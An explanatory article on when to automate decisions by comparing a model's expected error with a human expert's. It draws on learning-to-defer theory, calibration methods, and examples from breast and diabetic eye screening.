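# Automating a decision only when the model's expected error is below the human's: the rule and how human error is estimated

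## The rule and the quantities it compares

Statistical models can now make many decisions that trained people make, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. An organisation with such a model has to choose which decisions to leave to it. It can use a comparison rule, which automates a case only if the model's expected error on it is below the human's. A case is one instance to decide, such as one mammogram or one patient. Automating a case means letting the model's decision stand without a human decision, and deferring it means sending it to a human expert. Expected error is the probability of a wrong decision given the information available about the case. Where some mistakes are worse than others, each possible mistake is also weighted by its severity.

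Write x for that information, M(x) for the model's expected error and H(x) for the human's. The rule is then:

> Automate the case if M(x) < H(x); otherwise defer it.

The comparison can cover a whole task or go case by case. An average comparison totals each side's errors over all the cases and assigns the whole task to the side with the smaller total. Comparisons between models and doctors usually take this form, with one accuracy figure for each side. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, objected that this reduces automation to a choice between automating every case and automating none. A case-by-case comparison applies the inequality to each x. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, for any fixed model, the best way to divide cases between the model and the human is to set a threshold on the difference between their losses on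 each case. If there is no limit on how many cases the experts can take, the threshold is zero, which gives the inequality above.

An example shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Of 100 cases, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. The model errs on 1% of the easy cases and 15% of the hard ones, while the human errs on 3% of the easy cases and 8% of the hard ones.

| Who decides | Errors on 80 easy cases | Errors on 20 hard cases | Errors per 100 cases |
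|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Human decides everything | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Model takes easy cases, human takes hard ones | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The model's average error is 3.8% and the human's is 4.0%, so giving the model the whole task removes one error in every 500 cases, while splitting the task between them removes eight. Splitting the task can still help when the model's average error is higher than the human's. If the human erred on only 6% of the hard cases, the human average would be 3.6% and a comparison of averages would assign the model no cases, although it would still make a third as many mistakes as the human on the easy 80. Raghu and colleagues found a real example of divided strengths in eye photographs, where the model did better overall but doctors had the lower error probability on about 5% of images.

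The gain depends on being able to tell easy cases from hard ones before deciding them. If nothing in x separates them, every case has the same expected errors, 3.8% and 4.0%, and the case-by-case rule gives the same result as comparing the averages.

### Two medical tasks

Much of the evidence about the rule comes from two screening tasks. One is grading photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina. The disease is treatable if caught early but remains a leading cause of blindness. A grader assigns each photograph one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Researchers often reduce these to two by asking whether the disease is "referable", meaning moderate or worse, so that the patient needs a specialist. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of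 reference standards*, compared the majority verdict of three ophthalmologists with a consensus of retina specialists. They traced 36% of the discrepancies to missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls) and 20% to artefacts in the image, such as dust on the lens.

The other task is reading screening mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. England's programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. Under double reading, two readers examine each woman's images and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides, which is called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers would recall. According to an audit standard from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, about 10% of detected cancers are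 picked up by one reader and missed by the other.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. According to the NHS guidance *Breast screening* (updated in November 2024), about 9 of every 1,000 women screened in England have a cancer found at screening, and about 3 have an interval cancer. The programme still requires two human readers. In November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial of AI-aided screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

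### What has to be settled before comparing

M(x) and H(x) can be calculated only after someone decides what counts as an error. If every mistake counted the same in breast cancer screening, the comparison rule would favour automating every decision with a program that called every mammogram normal and never found a cancer. That program would be wrong about roughly 12 women in 1,000, the 9 with detectable cancers and the 3 with interval cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied 115,973 NHS mammograms. The first reader recalled 5.5% of women and found 7.5 cancers per 1,000, which leaves about 47 false alarms per 1,000, far more than the program's 12 errors.

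The remedy is to weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does and compare expected harm. This can change who should decide a case. Suppose that in the 100-case example all the model's errors on hard cases are false alarms and all the human's are misses. If both kinds of mistake have equal weight, the human should decide the hard cases, with 8 errors per 100 against the model's 15. If a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm, the human's weighted total rises to 16 against the model's 15, and the model should take those cases too. For retinopathy, the most harmful mistake is failing to refer a patient who needs it, because that patient may go blind.

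An organisation may also consider a machine's mistakes worse than a person's, perhaps because they are harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues account for this by multiplying the model's errors by λ, so the test becomes λM(x) < H(x). In the example, the model fails the test on average error once λ exceeds about 1.05. If the test is applied case by case, the model still handles the 80 easy cases until λ reaches 3.

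Measuring error also requires a reference standard, the answer treated as true. For eye photographs, this is usually other experts' opinion. Researchers can take a majority vote, let a senior grader settle disputes, or have the graders discuss each disputed image until they agree, which is called adjudication. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade images alone and then adjudicate. Measured against the adjudicated grades, each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had caught 88%. These figures may overstate the specialists' accuracy, since the same three people set the standard. The choice of standard also affected the model's measured performance. Sharper input images barely improved its detection of mild or worse disease when the team scored it against majority votes. Against adjudicated grades, they raised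 its AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. AUC measures how well the model ranks diseased images above healthy ones.

Whether a grader or model makes the right decision about a retinal photograph depends on the referral rules as well as the condition of the retina. In a table in the English grading guidance, *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (updated in December 2025), patients with moderate retinopathy are referred to an ophthalmologist in England but screened again after six months in Scotland. Elsewhere in the guidance, lower-risk patients within that English grade are sent for more photographs first. Graders should also no longer refer patients for venous loops, a looping of the retinal veins.

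For mammograms, the standard depends mainly on how long researchers wait. Kelly and colleagues evaluated a Google system whose sensitivity, the share of cancers it flagged, was 91% when they counted only cancers found at that screening. It fell to 54% when they followed the women for 39 months and added cancers found between screenings (interval cancers) and at the next round. The shorter standard favours the human readers, because it counts a cancer only if the screening process caught it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the two human readers between them had recalled 100% of screen-detected cancers before arbitration, which is true almost by definition. The longer standard is harsh because it includes cancers that were not visible on the earlier mammogram. The NHS guidance estimates that this was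 the case for 80% of women with interval cancers, and that most readers would have spotted the cancer in only 7%. The programme misses cancer in 3 women in 1,000 if all interval cancers count as errors, and in about 1 in 5,000 if only that 7% do.

The human comparator is the human process the model is compared with. It could be one named expert, an average expert, a panel, or an expert who sees the model's advice. Kelly and colleagues chose the first reader for their main comparison as the fairest stand-in for a typical reader, since in four of their five screening services the second reader could see the first one's opinion. Among women attending for the first time, the system would have recalled 7.1%, while the first reader recalled 11.8% and the final consensus recalled 8.5%. The system would therefore have recalled about two-fifths fewer women than the first reader, but only about one-sixth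 fewer than the consensus. The first reader is a sensible comparator if the model will replace one of two readers and a human will still decide on every case. If the model will make the decision alone, it should be compared with the process that would otherwise have decided the woman's case, which in England is the consensus.

Automation can also change the human error that the model is compared with. Raghu and colleagues treat human error as depending on effort, such as the number of doctors who look at a case. In the 100-case example, a clinic that automates the easy cases frees 80 readings, enough to give every hard case five opinions instead of one. Its error on those cases might then fall below 8%.

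The model and the human rarely work from the same information. The Google system does not use a woman's earlier mammograms, while human readers do. The readers in Warren and colleagues' study reported that earlier images changed their decision in 60% of the arbitrated cases that had them. Consistent with this, Kelly and colleagues found that the system recalled fewer women than the human readers on first screens, where there are no earlier images, and more on later ones. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* that doctors grading a patient's eyes may also know the patient's age, symptoms and medical history, while the model has only the photograph.

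If the software that assigns cases has only the photograph, H(x) is the doctor's chance of error averaged over everything else the doctor might learn. For example, two patients might have identical photographs, but the doctor's chance of error is 2% for one, whose notes are informative, and 10% for the other. The software has to use the average, 6%, for both, so it will defer both or neither.

### Why the human side is harder to estimate

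A model can process any number of past cases with known outcomes. Kelly and colleagues could break down their system's results by age, ethnicity, breast density and make of scanner, but some groups still had too few cancers for firm conclusions. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

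An individual reader needs roughly four to five years to find 150 to 200 cancers. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covers 759 readers in England over three years. The median radiologist examined about 16,500 women's mammograms, and first readers detected 7.55 cancers per 1,000. At that rate, the radiologist would find about 125 cancers in three years. Finding 150 to 200 would be enough to estimate one overall figure, but the case-by-case rule needs a separate figure for each kind of case. There is even less data on misses. The national database does not link interval cancers to individual readers, so the misses known for each reader are mostly cancers that they passed as first reader and the other reader caught. There are between 0.5 and 1 of these per 1,000 first readings, or a few a year for each reader. Under the Royal College's audit standard, individual rates are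 therefore expected to vary by chance from year to year.

Pooling all the readers gives a precise average but hides the differences between them. In the same English data, readers with 2,000 cases a year recalled 5.8% of women and those with 15,000 recalled 3.8%, with no difference in the cancers they found. A pooled figure would understate the false alarms of the low-volume readers and overstate those of the high-volume ones.

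Using the human's average error rate for every case can assign cases wrongly, even when M(x) is estimated carefully. The average does no harm in the 100-case example, where a flat human error rate of 4% still sends the easy cases to the model and the hard ones to the human. But suppose the human errs on 0.5% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, which also averages 4.0%. The flat rate produces the same division as before, which now results in 4.4 errors per 100 cases, more than if either the model or the human decided every case. Sending the easy cases to the human and the hard ones to the model reduces this to 3.4.

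## Theory: when comparing expected errors gives the best division of cases

### From rejecting a case to deferring it

The comparison rule grew out of an older problem, in which a classifier may decline to answer. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow began formally analysing this option in papers from 1957 and 1970. The simplest version of the problem sets a fixed penalty for declining, or rejecting, a case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out the resulting rule, known as Chow's rule. The classifier should answer if the expected loss of its best answer is below the rejection penalty, and reject the case if it is above. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

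An organisation that finds it hard to assign a loss to rejecting a case can instead limit the share of cases that the classifier rejects, or set a maximum error rate for those it answers. Franc and colleagues proved that these goals all lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a threshold, and that only the threshold differs between them.

A fixed penalty for rejection ignores who decides the case next. Usually it is a person, who will be better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but performs poorly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model should pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper shows that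 Chow's setting is a special case of its own, in which the later decision-maker has the same loss on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the best rule for a human whose error varies from case to case. Suppose that all mistakes count equally, and write p(y | x) for the probability that y is the true answer given the information x. If the model answers y, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(y | x). Its best choice is therefore the most probable answer, which gives M(x) = 1 − max p(y | x). If the case goes to the human, the probability of a mistake is H(x) = 1 − P(human correct | x). The overall error rate is the average, over all cases, of whichever of these two figures applies. Since the choice on one case does not change the error on any other, picking the smaller figure every time gives the lowest total:

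> Defer if P(human correct | x) ≥ max p(y | x); otherwise automate.

This is the comparison rule, written in terms of being right instead of wrong. It requires only the probability that the human is right and the probability that the model is right in each case. Whether they tend to make the same mistakes does not matter, because only one of them decides each case.

In practice, p(y | x) is unknown, and a model does not always pick the most probable answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the rule for any two fixed deciders. It replaces max p(y | x) with the probability that the model's actual answer is right. The second decider in the paper is another neural network rather than a person, but the proof uses only each decider's probability of being right.

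A common shortcut is to defer whenever the model's confidence is low, without estimating the human's error. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this works as well as the full rule if ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by the model's advantage over the second decider. The two rankings match when the second decider is equally reliable on every case, as in Chow's setting.

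The shortcut of deferring whenever the first model's confidence is low can fail badly when the second decider is a specialist. In one of their experiments, the first model classified images of all kinds, and the second was trained on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. The shortcut sent the specialist difficult images of other things, on which it did even worse than the first model. A rule that used both models' confidence deferred mainly dog pictures and was more accurate. The shortcut also wastes the second decider's time on cases that nobody can decide, such as a photograph too blurred to grade.

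### Human effort, costlier machine errors and the price of time

The derivation treats the human's error on a case as fixed, whereas Raghu and colleagues let it depend on effort. They write g(x) for the model's error and f(x, k) for the human error after k units of effort, where a unit could be one doctor's opinion or a minute of attention. With a total budget of B units, the task is to choose a set S of cases to automate, and an amount of effort k for each of the others, so as to

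> minimise the sum of g(x) over the cases in S, plus the sum of f(x, k) over the rest, using no more than B units of effort.

When the budget of human readings is fixed, automating some cases frees readings for others, which can reduce total errors even if the human is better than the model at every kind of case. Suppose that in the 100-case example the human errs on 0.5% of the 80 easy cases and 8% of the 20 hard ones, while the model errs on 1% and 15%. With one reading per case, the comparison rule automates nothing, and the clinic makes 2.0 errors per 100 cases. Automating the easy cases raises the errors on them from 0.4 to 0.8 but frees 80 readings, enough to give each hard case five readings instead of one. If the extra readings halve the human's error rate on hard cases to 4%, errors on those cases fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and the total falls to 1.6, a gain that the comparison misses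 if it holds effort per case fixed.

Solving the full problem would require knowing how much every case benefits from each extra unit of effort. Raghu and colleagues simplified it by giving every deferred case the same effort. They then computed a triage score for each case:

> triage score = f(x, k) − g(x)

A high score means the model's advantage is large. For any given share of cases to automate, it is best to automate those with the highest scores. Automating more cases leaves more human effort for each remaining one, so the procedure tries different shares and keeps the one with the lowest total error. This method was tested on eye photographs.

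The table shows how the total weighted errors in the original 100-case example change with λ, the weight on the model's errors.

| Who decides | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Model takes easy cases, human takes hard ones | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Human decides everything | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The easy cases stay automated with λ = 2. With λ = 4, the human should decide everything, because the model's weighted error on the easy cases is then 4% against the human's 3%. Sorting the cases more finely could allow some of them to stay automated. Suppose the model never errs on 40 of the easy cases and errs on 2% of the other 40, while the human errs on 3% of both groups. The first 40 can then stay automated however large λ is, and the weighted total for λ = 4 falls from 4.0 to 2.8.

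Human time costs money and is often scarce. If each deferred case costs c, measured as a fraction of the harm of one human error, the rule becomes:

> Automate if λM(x) < H(x) + c; otherwise defer.

With λ = 1, the human's advantage on each hard case is 7 percentage points, so deferring is worthwhile only if c is below 0.07, meaning that an error does at least 14 times as much harm as a reading costs. If c is 0.1, the clinic should automate everything, even though the human is more accurate on the hard cases. Counting the human's time can also cancel the effect of a high λ. With λ = 4, the human's weighted advantage on an easy case is only one percentage point, so the clinic should return those cases to the model once c exceeds 0.01.

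A limit on how many cases people can take has the same effect as a cost. In the theorem from *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, such a limit can raise the threshold for deferring a case above zero. If the experts in the original example can take only 10 cases, they should take 10 of the hard ones, and the clinic makes 3.1 errors per 100 cases instead of 2.4. One more reading would prevent 0.07 errors, so the clinic should pay no more for it than preventing 0.07 errors is worth.

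Human error can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper replaces H(x) with an error that also depends on the time, and the same derivation gives the best rule at each moment. Its system estimates the human's current reliability from recent decisions, but it can use only decisions on deferred cases whose answers someone later checks.

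### Two ways to build the rule

The direct way to build the rule is to estimate M(x) and H(x) separately and compare them. Developers train a model to make the decision and estimate its error on each case. They then train an error predictor on past human decisions to estimate when the human will be wrong.

The estimate of human error has to describe the error of an actual human decision. Averaging several experts' answers before measuring the error gives a different figure, as *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* proves for squared error. For example, if the true value is 2 and two experts answer 1 and 3, their average is right, but a clinic that consults only one of them gets an answer that is off by 1.

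The alternative is learning to defer, which trains the model and the deferral decision together. The aim is to minimise the number of wrong decisions, but this is hard to do directly because that number jumps as the model's parameters change. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag's network has one output for each possible answer and one extra output for deferring. A standard function called softmax turns the outputs into shares that add up to 1, and the system takes whichever action has the largest share. For a case with true answer y and human decision m, the loss is:

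> loss = −log(share of y) − [m = y] × log(share of deferring)

The term [m = y] is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. Since −log of a share gets smaller as the share grows, the first part rewards the network for favouring the true answer on every case. The second part rewards it for favouring deferral only when the human was right. When the human was wrong, any share given to deferral leaves less for the true answer, so training reduces the deferral share.

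With enough data and a flexible enough network, the shares become proportional to the probabilities used in the comparison rule. Suppose each case in the 100-case example is a yes-or-no question. On a hard case, the more likely answer has an 85% probability and the human is right 92% of the time. These two probabilities and the 15% for the other answer sum to 1.92. Dividing by that sum gives shares of 44% for answering and 48% for deferring, so the system defers. On an easy case, the shares are 50.3% for answering and 49.2% for deferring, so it answers. The loss is therefore consistent, which means that minimising it leads to the optimal rule in the limit.

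Estimating both errors separately is consistent too, as Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge. They argue that it can do worse when data are scarce or the model is too simple to fit every case. In 2020 they compared the two methods using mostly simulated experts:

- On a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the simulated expert was perfect on five categories and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate estimation 62.3%. With all the training images, and averaged over experts of different skill, the gap was about one percentage point.
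- On a set of about 25,000 tweets that might contain hate speech, the methods performed almost equally, at 92.9% and 92.4% for one of the simulated experts.
- On artificial data with two groups of cases, one of which the expert handled as well as possible, a simple linear model did 6.4 points better with joint training (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1).

The last result depended on a weight, α, which reduces the importance of learning the true answer on cases that the human gets right. Joint training beat separate estimation only when α was zero, which made the model ignore those cases. When α was 0.5 or 1, the two methods performed equally well. The linear model could not fit both groups, so it did best by leaving one to the human.

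*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* gives a general condition under which this kind of specialisation helps. After a model has trained on all cases, any small change to its parameters that improves it on some cases makes it worse on others, and the two effects cancel out. If the human then takes some of the cases, the effects on the rest may no longer cancel out, and when they don't, some change to the parameters will reduce the model's error on the cases it keeps.

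For example, a model might have to predict the same number for every case, when half the cases have a true value of 1 and half have 3. To minimise squared error over all of them, the model should predict 2. If the human takes the cases with a value of 3, the model should predict 1, which is right for every case it keeps.

The paper's training method repeatedly ranks the training cases by the model's loss minus the human's, keeps those where the model does best relative to the human, and trains the model further on only those cases. Under mild conditions, each round lowers the combined loss. The ranking uses the true answers and the human decisions, which are not available for new cases, so the method finally trains a second model to predict which cases to defer.

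A model trained only on the cases it keeps may do poorly on the others, which matters if the experts are unavailable one day or the clinic decides to automate more. Separate estimates are also easier to maintain. If a clinic replaces its readers, it can re-estimate H(x) and leave the diagnostic model alone, while a jointly trained system may need retraining. The loss used in joint training has also needed fixes, and Mou and colleagues list later papers that address poor calibration and underfitting in learning to defer. For a clinic with plenty of data and a strong existing model, the experiments above give little reason to prefer joint training.

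### What a wrongly assigned case costs

Neither method will assign every case correctly. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that sending a case to the wrong decider adds |M(x) − H(x)| to its expected error. If the model's error is 5% and the human's is 5.5%, the wrong choice adds half a percentage point, or 5 errors in 1,000 such cases. Wrong choices therefore add little error when the two expected errors are close, which is also when it is hardest to tell which is lower.

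This leads to a simple bound on the total damage. Write M̂(x) and Ĥ(x) for the estimates of the two errors. The rule picks the wrong side only if the estimates put M and H in the wrong order. For that to happen, the estimates together must be off by at least the true gap. The added error on any case is therefore at most:

> |M̂(x) − M(x)| + |Ĥ(x) − H(x)|

Averaging this over all cases bounds the total loss from wrong assignments. If the model's errors count λ times as much as the human's, the first term is multiplied by λ.

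The bound can be far above the actual loss. In the earlier example, the human errs on 0.5% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, while the software uses an estimate of 4% for every case. That estimate is off by 3.5 percentage points on 80 cases and by 14 points on 20 cases, so the bound is 5.6 extra errors per 100 cases. The software assigns every case to the wrong side, but the human's and the model's error rates differ by only 0.5 points on the easy cases and 3 points on the hard ones, so the actual loss is 1.0 extra error per 100 cases.

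Only the difference between the two errors matters for the decision, so it can make sense to estimate that difference directly. If both estimates are 3 points too high, the rule assigns every case as it would with perfect estimates, provided that both kinds of error have the same weight. In one method they tested, Jitkrittum and colleagues took past cases that both deciders had handled and labeled each case 1 if only the second decider was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a small network to predict this label for new cases.

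The loss from using such predictions provably has two parts. One shrinks as the number of past cases grows, and the other depends on how well the chosen type of network can represent the true difference. In practice, even a small network can still learn the quirks of its training cases. In one experiment, a network with only two small hidden layers fitted its training data well but did poorly on new images.

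### When combining both answers does better

The comparison rule finds the best way to choose between the model's answer and the human's, but a system that uses both may do better than either. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The software has only the first fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor has only the second, perhaps from the patient's own account.

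| First fact (software) | Second fact (doctor) | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A |
| No | Yes | B |
| Yes | No | C |
| Yes | Yes | D |

If the first fact is "no", the software can only guess whether the condition is A or B. If the second fact is "no", the doctor can only guess between A and C. Each is right half the time on every case, so the comparison rule gives no reason to prefer either. Accuracy stays at 50% whatever share of the cases is deferred, even though a system with both facts would always be right.

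The 50% limit depends on the doctor guessing at random. If the doctor always chose A over C and B over D, they would be right whenever the first fact was "no" and wrong whenever it was "yes". The software could then defer the "no" cases to the doctor and keep the "yes" cases, which would raise accuracy to 75%, still well below what is possible using both facts together.

Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose learning to ask. The model decides some cases alone, and on the others a second model combines the human's input with the original information, with expected error C(x). If there is a limit on how often the system can ask the human, the best rule is to ask when M(x) − C(x) is above a threshold. This rule has the same form as the comparison rule, with C(x) in place of the human's expected error.

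A system that combines the model's and the human's judgments well is never less accurate than either alone, since it could always copy whichever is better. If the system used human input perfectly, leaving the human out of a case would never improve accuracy. The reason to automate a case would then be that asking the human reduces the expected error too little to justify the cost.

For many medical decisions, however, the simple rule gives up nothing. Suppose the decision is yes or no, and the human also gives a plain yes or no. For a given x, a system that receives this verdict has only four options:

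- answer yes whatever the human says
- answer no whatever the human says
- repeat the human's answer
- reverse the human's answer

When a decision is yes or no, a rule for combining the model and the human can do one of four things on a given kind of case. It can always answer yes, always answer no, repeat the human's answer, or reverse it. A good model already picks the better of the two fixed answers, and repeating the human's answer is the same as deferring. Reversing it helps only if the human is wrong more often than right on that kind of case. Otherwise, no combination can beat choosing the better of the model and the human.

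The easy cases in the 100-case example show why. Suppose the human's error rate is 3% whichever answer is true. When the human and the model disagree, the human is about three times as likely as the model to be wrong (0.99 × 0.03 against 0.01 × 0.97). The combination should therefore keep the model's answer whether or not the human agrees.

An experiment by Pugnana and colleagues fits this argument. They used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined by at least three physicians, and the task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. When a simulated expert gave only a plain verdict, learning to ask did no better than ordinary deferral. When the system received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral. Part of that gain may come from combining several physicians' opinions, since the plain verdict imitates only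 one physician.

Combining the human's answer with the model's can help more when the human's answer gives more information than a single yes or no. In the four-condition example, even the doctor's guess would be enough, since a guess of A or C reveals that the second fact is "no". The same can be true of numerical predictions. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature closely but always forecasts too high. If it is 3 degrees too high every day, its squared error is 9, and a comparison rule would never choose it over a model with a squared error of 4, even though subtracting 3 degrees would make its forecasts perfect.

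Montreuil and colleagues built a system that learns such corrections while also learning which experts are worth paying for. On four test datasets, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

Corrections like these require software that receives the human's answer and has enough past answers to learn from. In a clinic, the doctor often combines the two judgements instead, by looking at the model's advice before deciding. C(x) may then be higher than M(x), and experiments on people who receive such advice test how close they come to matching the model. If doctors with advice make more errors on some cases than the model does alone, the comparison rule favours automating those cases, even if a perfect combination would have done better.

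## Estimating the model's error on a single case

The comparison rule requires a value of M(x) for each new case before anyone knows whether the model's decision is right. The easiest source is the model's own output. Developers can also correct that output using past cases, compare several models, or train another model to predict the first one's errors.

### The model's own probability

A model that makes yes-or-no decisions usually outputs m, an estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. If this estimate is accurate and the model answers yes whenever m exceeds 0.5, its expected error is the smaller of m and 1 − m, so an output of 0.9 means an expected error of 10%. Raghu and colleagues used m(1 − m), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability m, as their simplest measure of uncertainty. It ranks cases in the same order as the expected error, but it is not an error probability.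 At m = 0.6, the expected error is 40% but m(1 − m) is only 0.24, so a clinic that compared 0.24 with a human error of 30% would automate a case it should leave to a human.

Both formulas assume a cut-off of 0.5. A screening programme may prefer a lower one, because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If the model refers every patient with m above 0.2, a patient with m = 0.3 has a 70% chance of being referred unnecessarily, whereas the chance of error at a cut-off of 0.5 would be 30%. The expected error is then 1 − m for patients the model refers and m for the rest, with each kind of mistake weighted by its harm.

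This method needs no extra data, but the probabilities from neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Raghu and colleagues therefore did not use m directly when they measured their model's error on eye photographs. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew one doctor's grade per image, counted how many grades called for referral, and referred the same number of images by model, choosing those with the highest m. The model's error on an image was the share of rounds in which its decision differed from the adjudicated grade. This calculation cannot provide M(x) for a new patient, who has no adjudicated grade.

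### Recalibration on past cases

Developers recalibrate a model by fitting a curve that maps its output to the observed error rate on past cases that have known answers and were not used in training. Temperature scaling fits one parameter, a constant that divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it is more flexible but needs more cases.

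The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups cases by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports calibration errors of 0.242 to 0.486 for two language models on medical exam questions. Temperature scaling reduced these errors by 82% to 93%.

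The table below shows how overconfidence affects the comparison rule. The model decided 1,000 past cases with known answers, which are grouped by the error that its output implies.

| Error implied by output | Cases | Model's actual error | Human error | Choice based on output | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 2% | 4% | Automate | Automate |
| 3% | 300 | 8% | 5% | Automate | Defer |
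| 10% | 200 | 20% | 8% | Defer | Defer |

If people decided every case, they would make 51 errors. Using the error rates implied by the model's output, the rule automates the first two groups, and the total is 50 errors. Using the actual error rates, it would automate only the first group, and the total would be 41. Because the model is overconfident, the clinic avoids only one of the ten errors it could have avoided. In the middle group, the human's 5% error rate lies between the model's implied 3% and its actual 8%, so the rule wrongly automates that group. The gap between implied and actual error is largest in the last group, but it does no harm there because the human's error rate is below both.

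Recalibration would replace the 3% with 8%. The 8% comes from 24 errors in 300 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 12%. That range is barely narrow enough to show that the human does better. With two errors in 30 cases, the range would be about 2% to 21%.

Recalibrating with a curve that always rises changes the model's probabilities but keeps the cases in the same order. This can correct how many cases a clinic automates, but it cannot help if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *RadAnnotate* (2026) used a language model to label radiology reports and found that recalibration cut automatic acceptance by 20% and raised the average match score of the accepted labels from 0.865 to 0.890.

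### Agreement among several models

Suppose two models each err on 10% of yes-or-no cases, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of cases and are both wrong on 1%, so their error rate when they agree is 1.2%. In practice, models often make the same mistakes. If each model shares half of its errors with the other, they agree on 90% of cases and are wrong on 5.6% of those. Developers can measure how often the models agree without knowing the correct answers, but they need past cases with known answers to estimate the error rate when the models agree.

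*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 172 questions from Spanish exams for specialist training, including Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. In Spanish, Jev made 12 errors, and GPT-6 Sol answered 11 of those questions correctly, so deferring to a human whenever the two disagreed would have caught nearly all of Jev's errors. If GPT-6 Sol had been making the decisions, the same rule would have caught no errors, because Jev shared its only departure from the official key, and would have deferred 11 questions that GPT-6 Sol had answered correctly.

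Requiring many models to agree can leave very little to automate. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open models whether brain MRI images showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Fewer than 1% of the abnormal images got a correct answer from all eight models.

### A separately trained error predictor

An error predictor uses past cases to learn where the main model goes wrong. It needs cases with known answers, including enough that the model got wrong. If the model errs on 4% of cases, 1,000 cases contain only 40 errors.

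Raghu and colleagues predicted the model's errors with a small neural network that received the model's internal summary of each eye photograph. They trained this predictor on the same images as the model, and the model may make fewer mistakes on those images than on new ones. They counted the model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the doctors' grades, even if the doctors were mistaken. The results varied between training runs. Each of three predictors ranked a second set of photographs from safest to riskiest, and one placed two of the model's errors only about a tenth of the way down its list.

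*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several methods on 10,705 answers from a small language model, nearly all to questions about a given passage. Each method was rated by its AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. A simple predictor that read the model's internal state scored about 0.88. A predictor given only the text scored 0.80, as did the average probability of the words in the answer. The confidence the model wrote alongside its answer scored close to chance.

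That written confidence nevertheless had a lower calibration error than the best predictor, 0.07 against 0.22. It took only eight values, and a threshold of 0.5 accepted almost every answer, including the wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch point out that a score that gave every answer the model's overall accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing cases. Recalibration can correct the predictor's probabilities, but it can't fix a score that ranks answers poorly.

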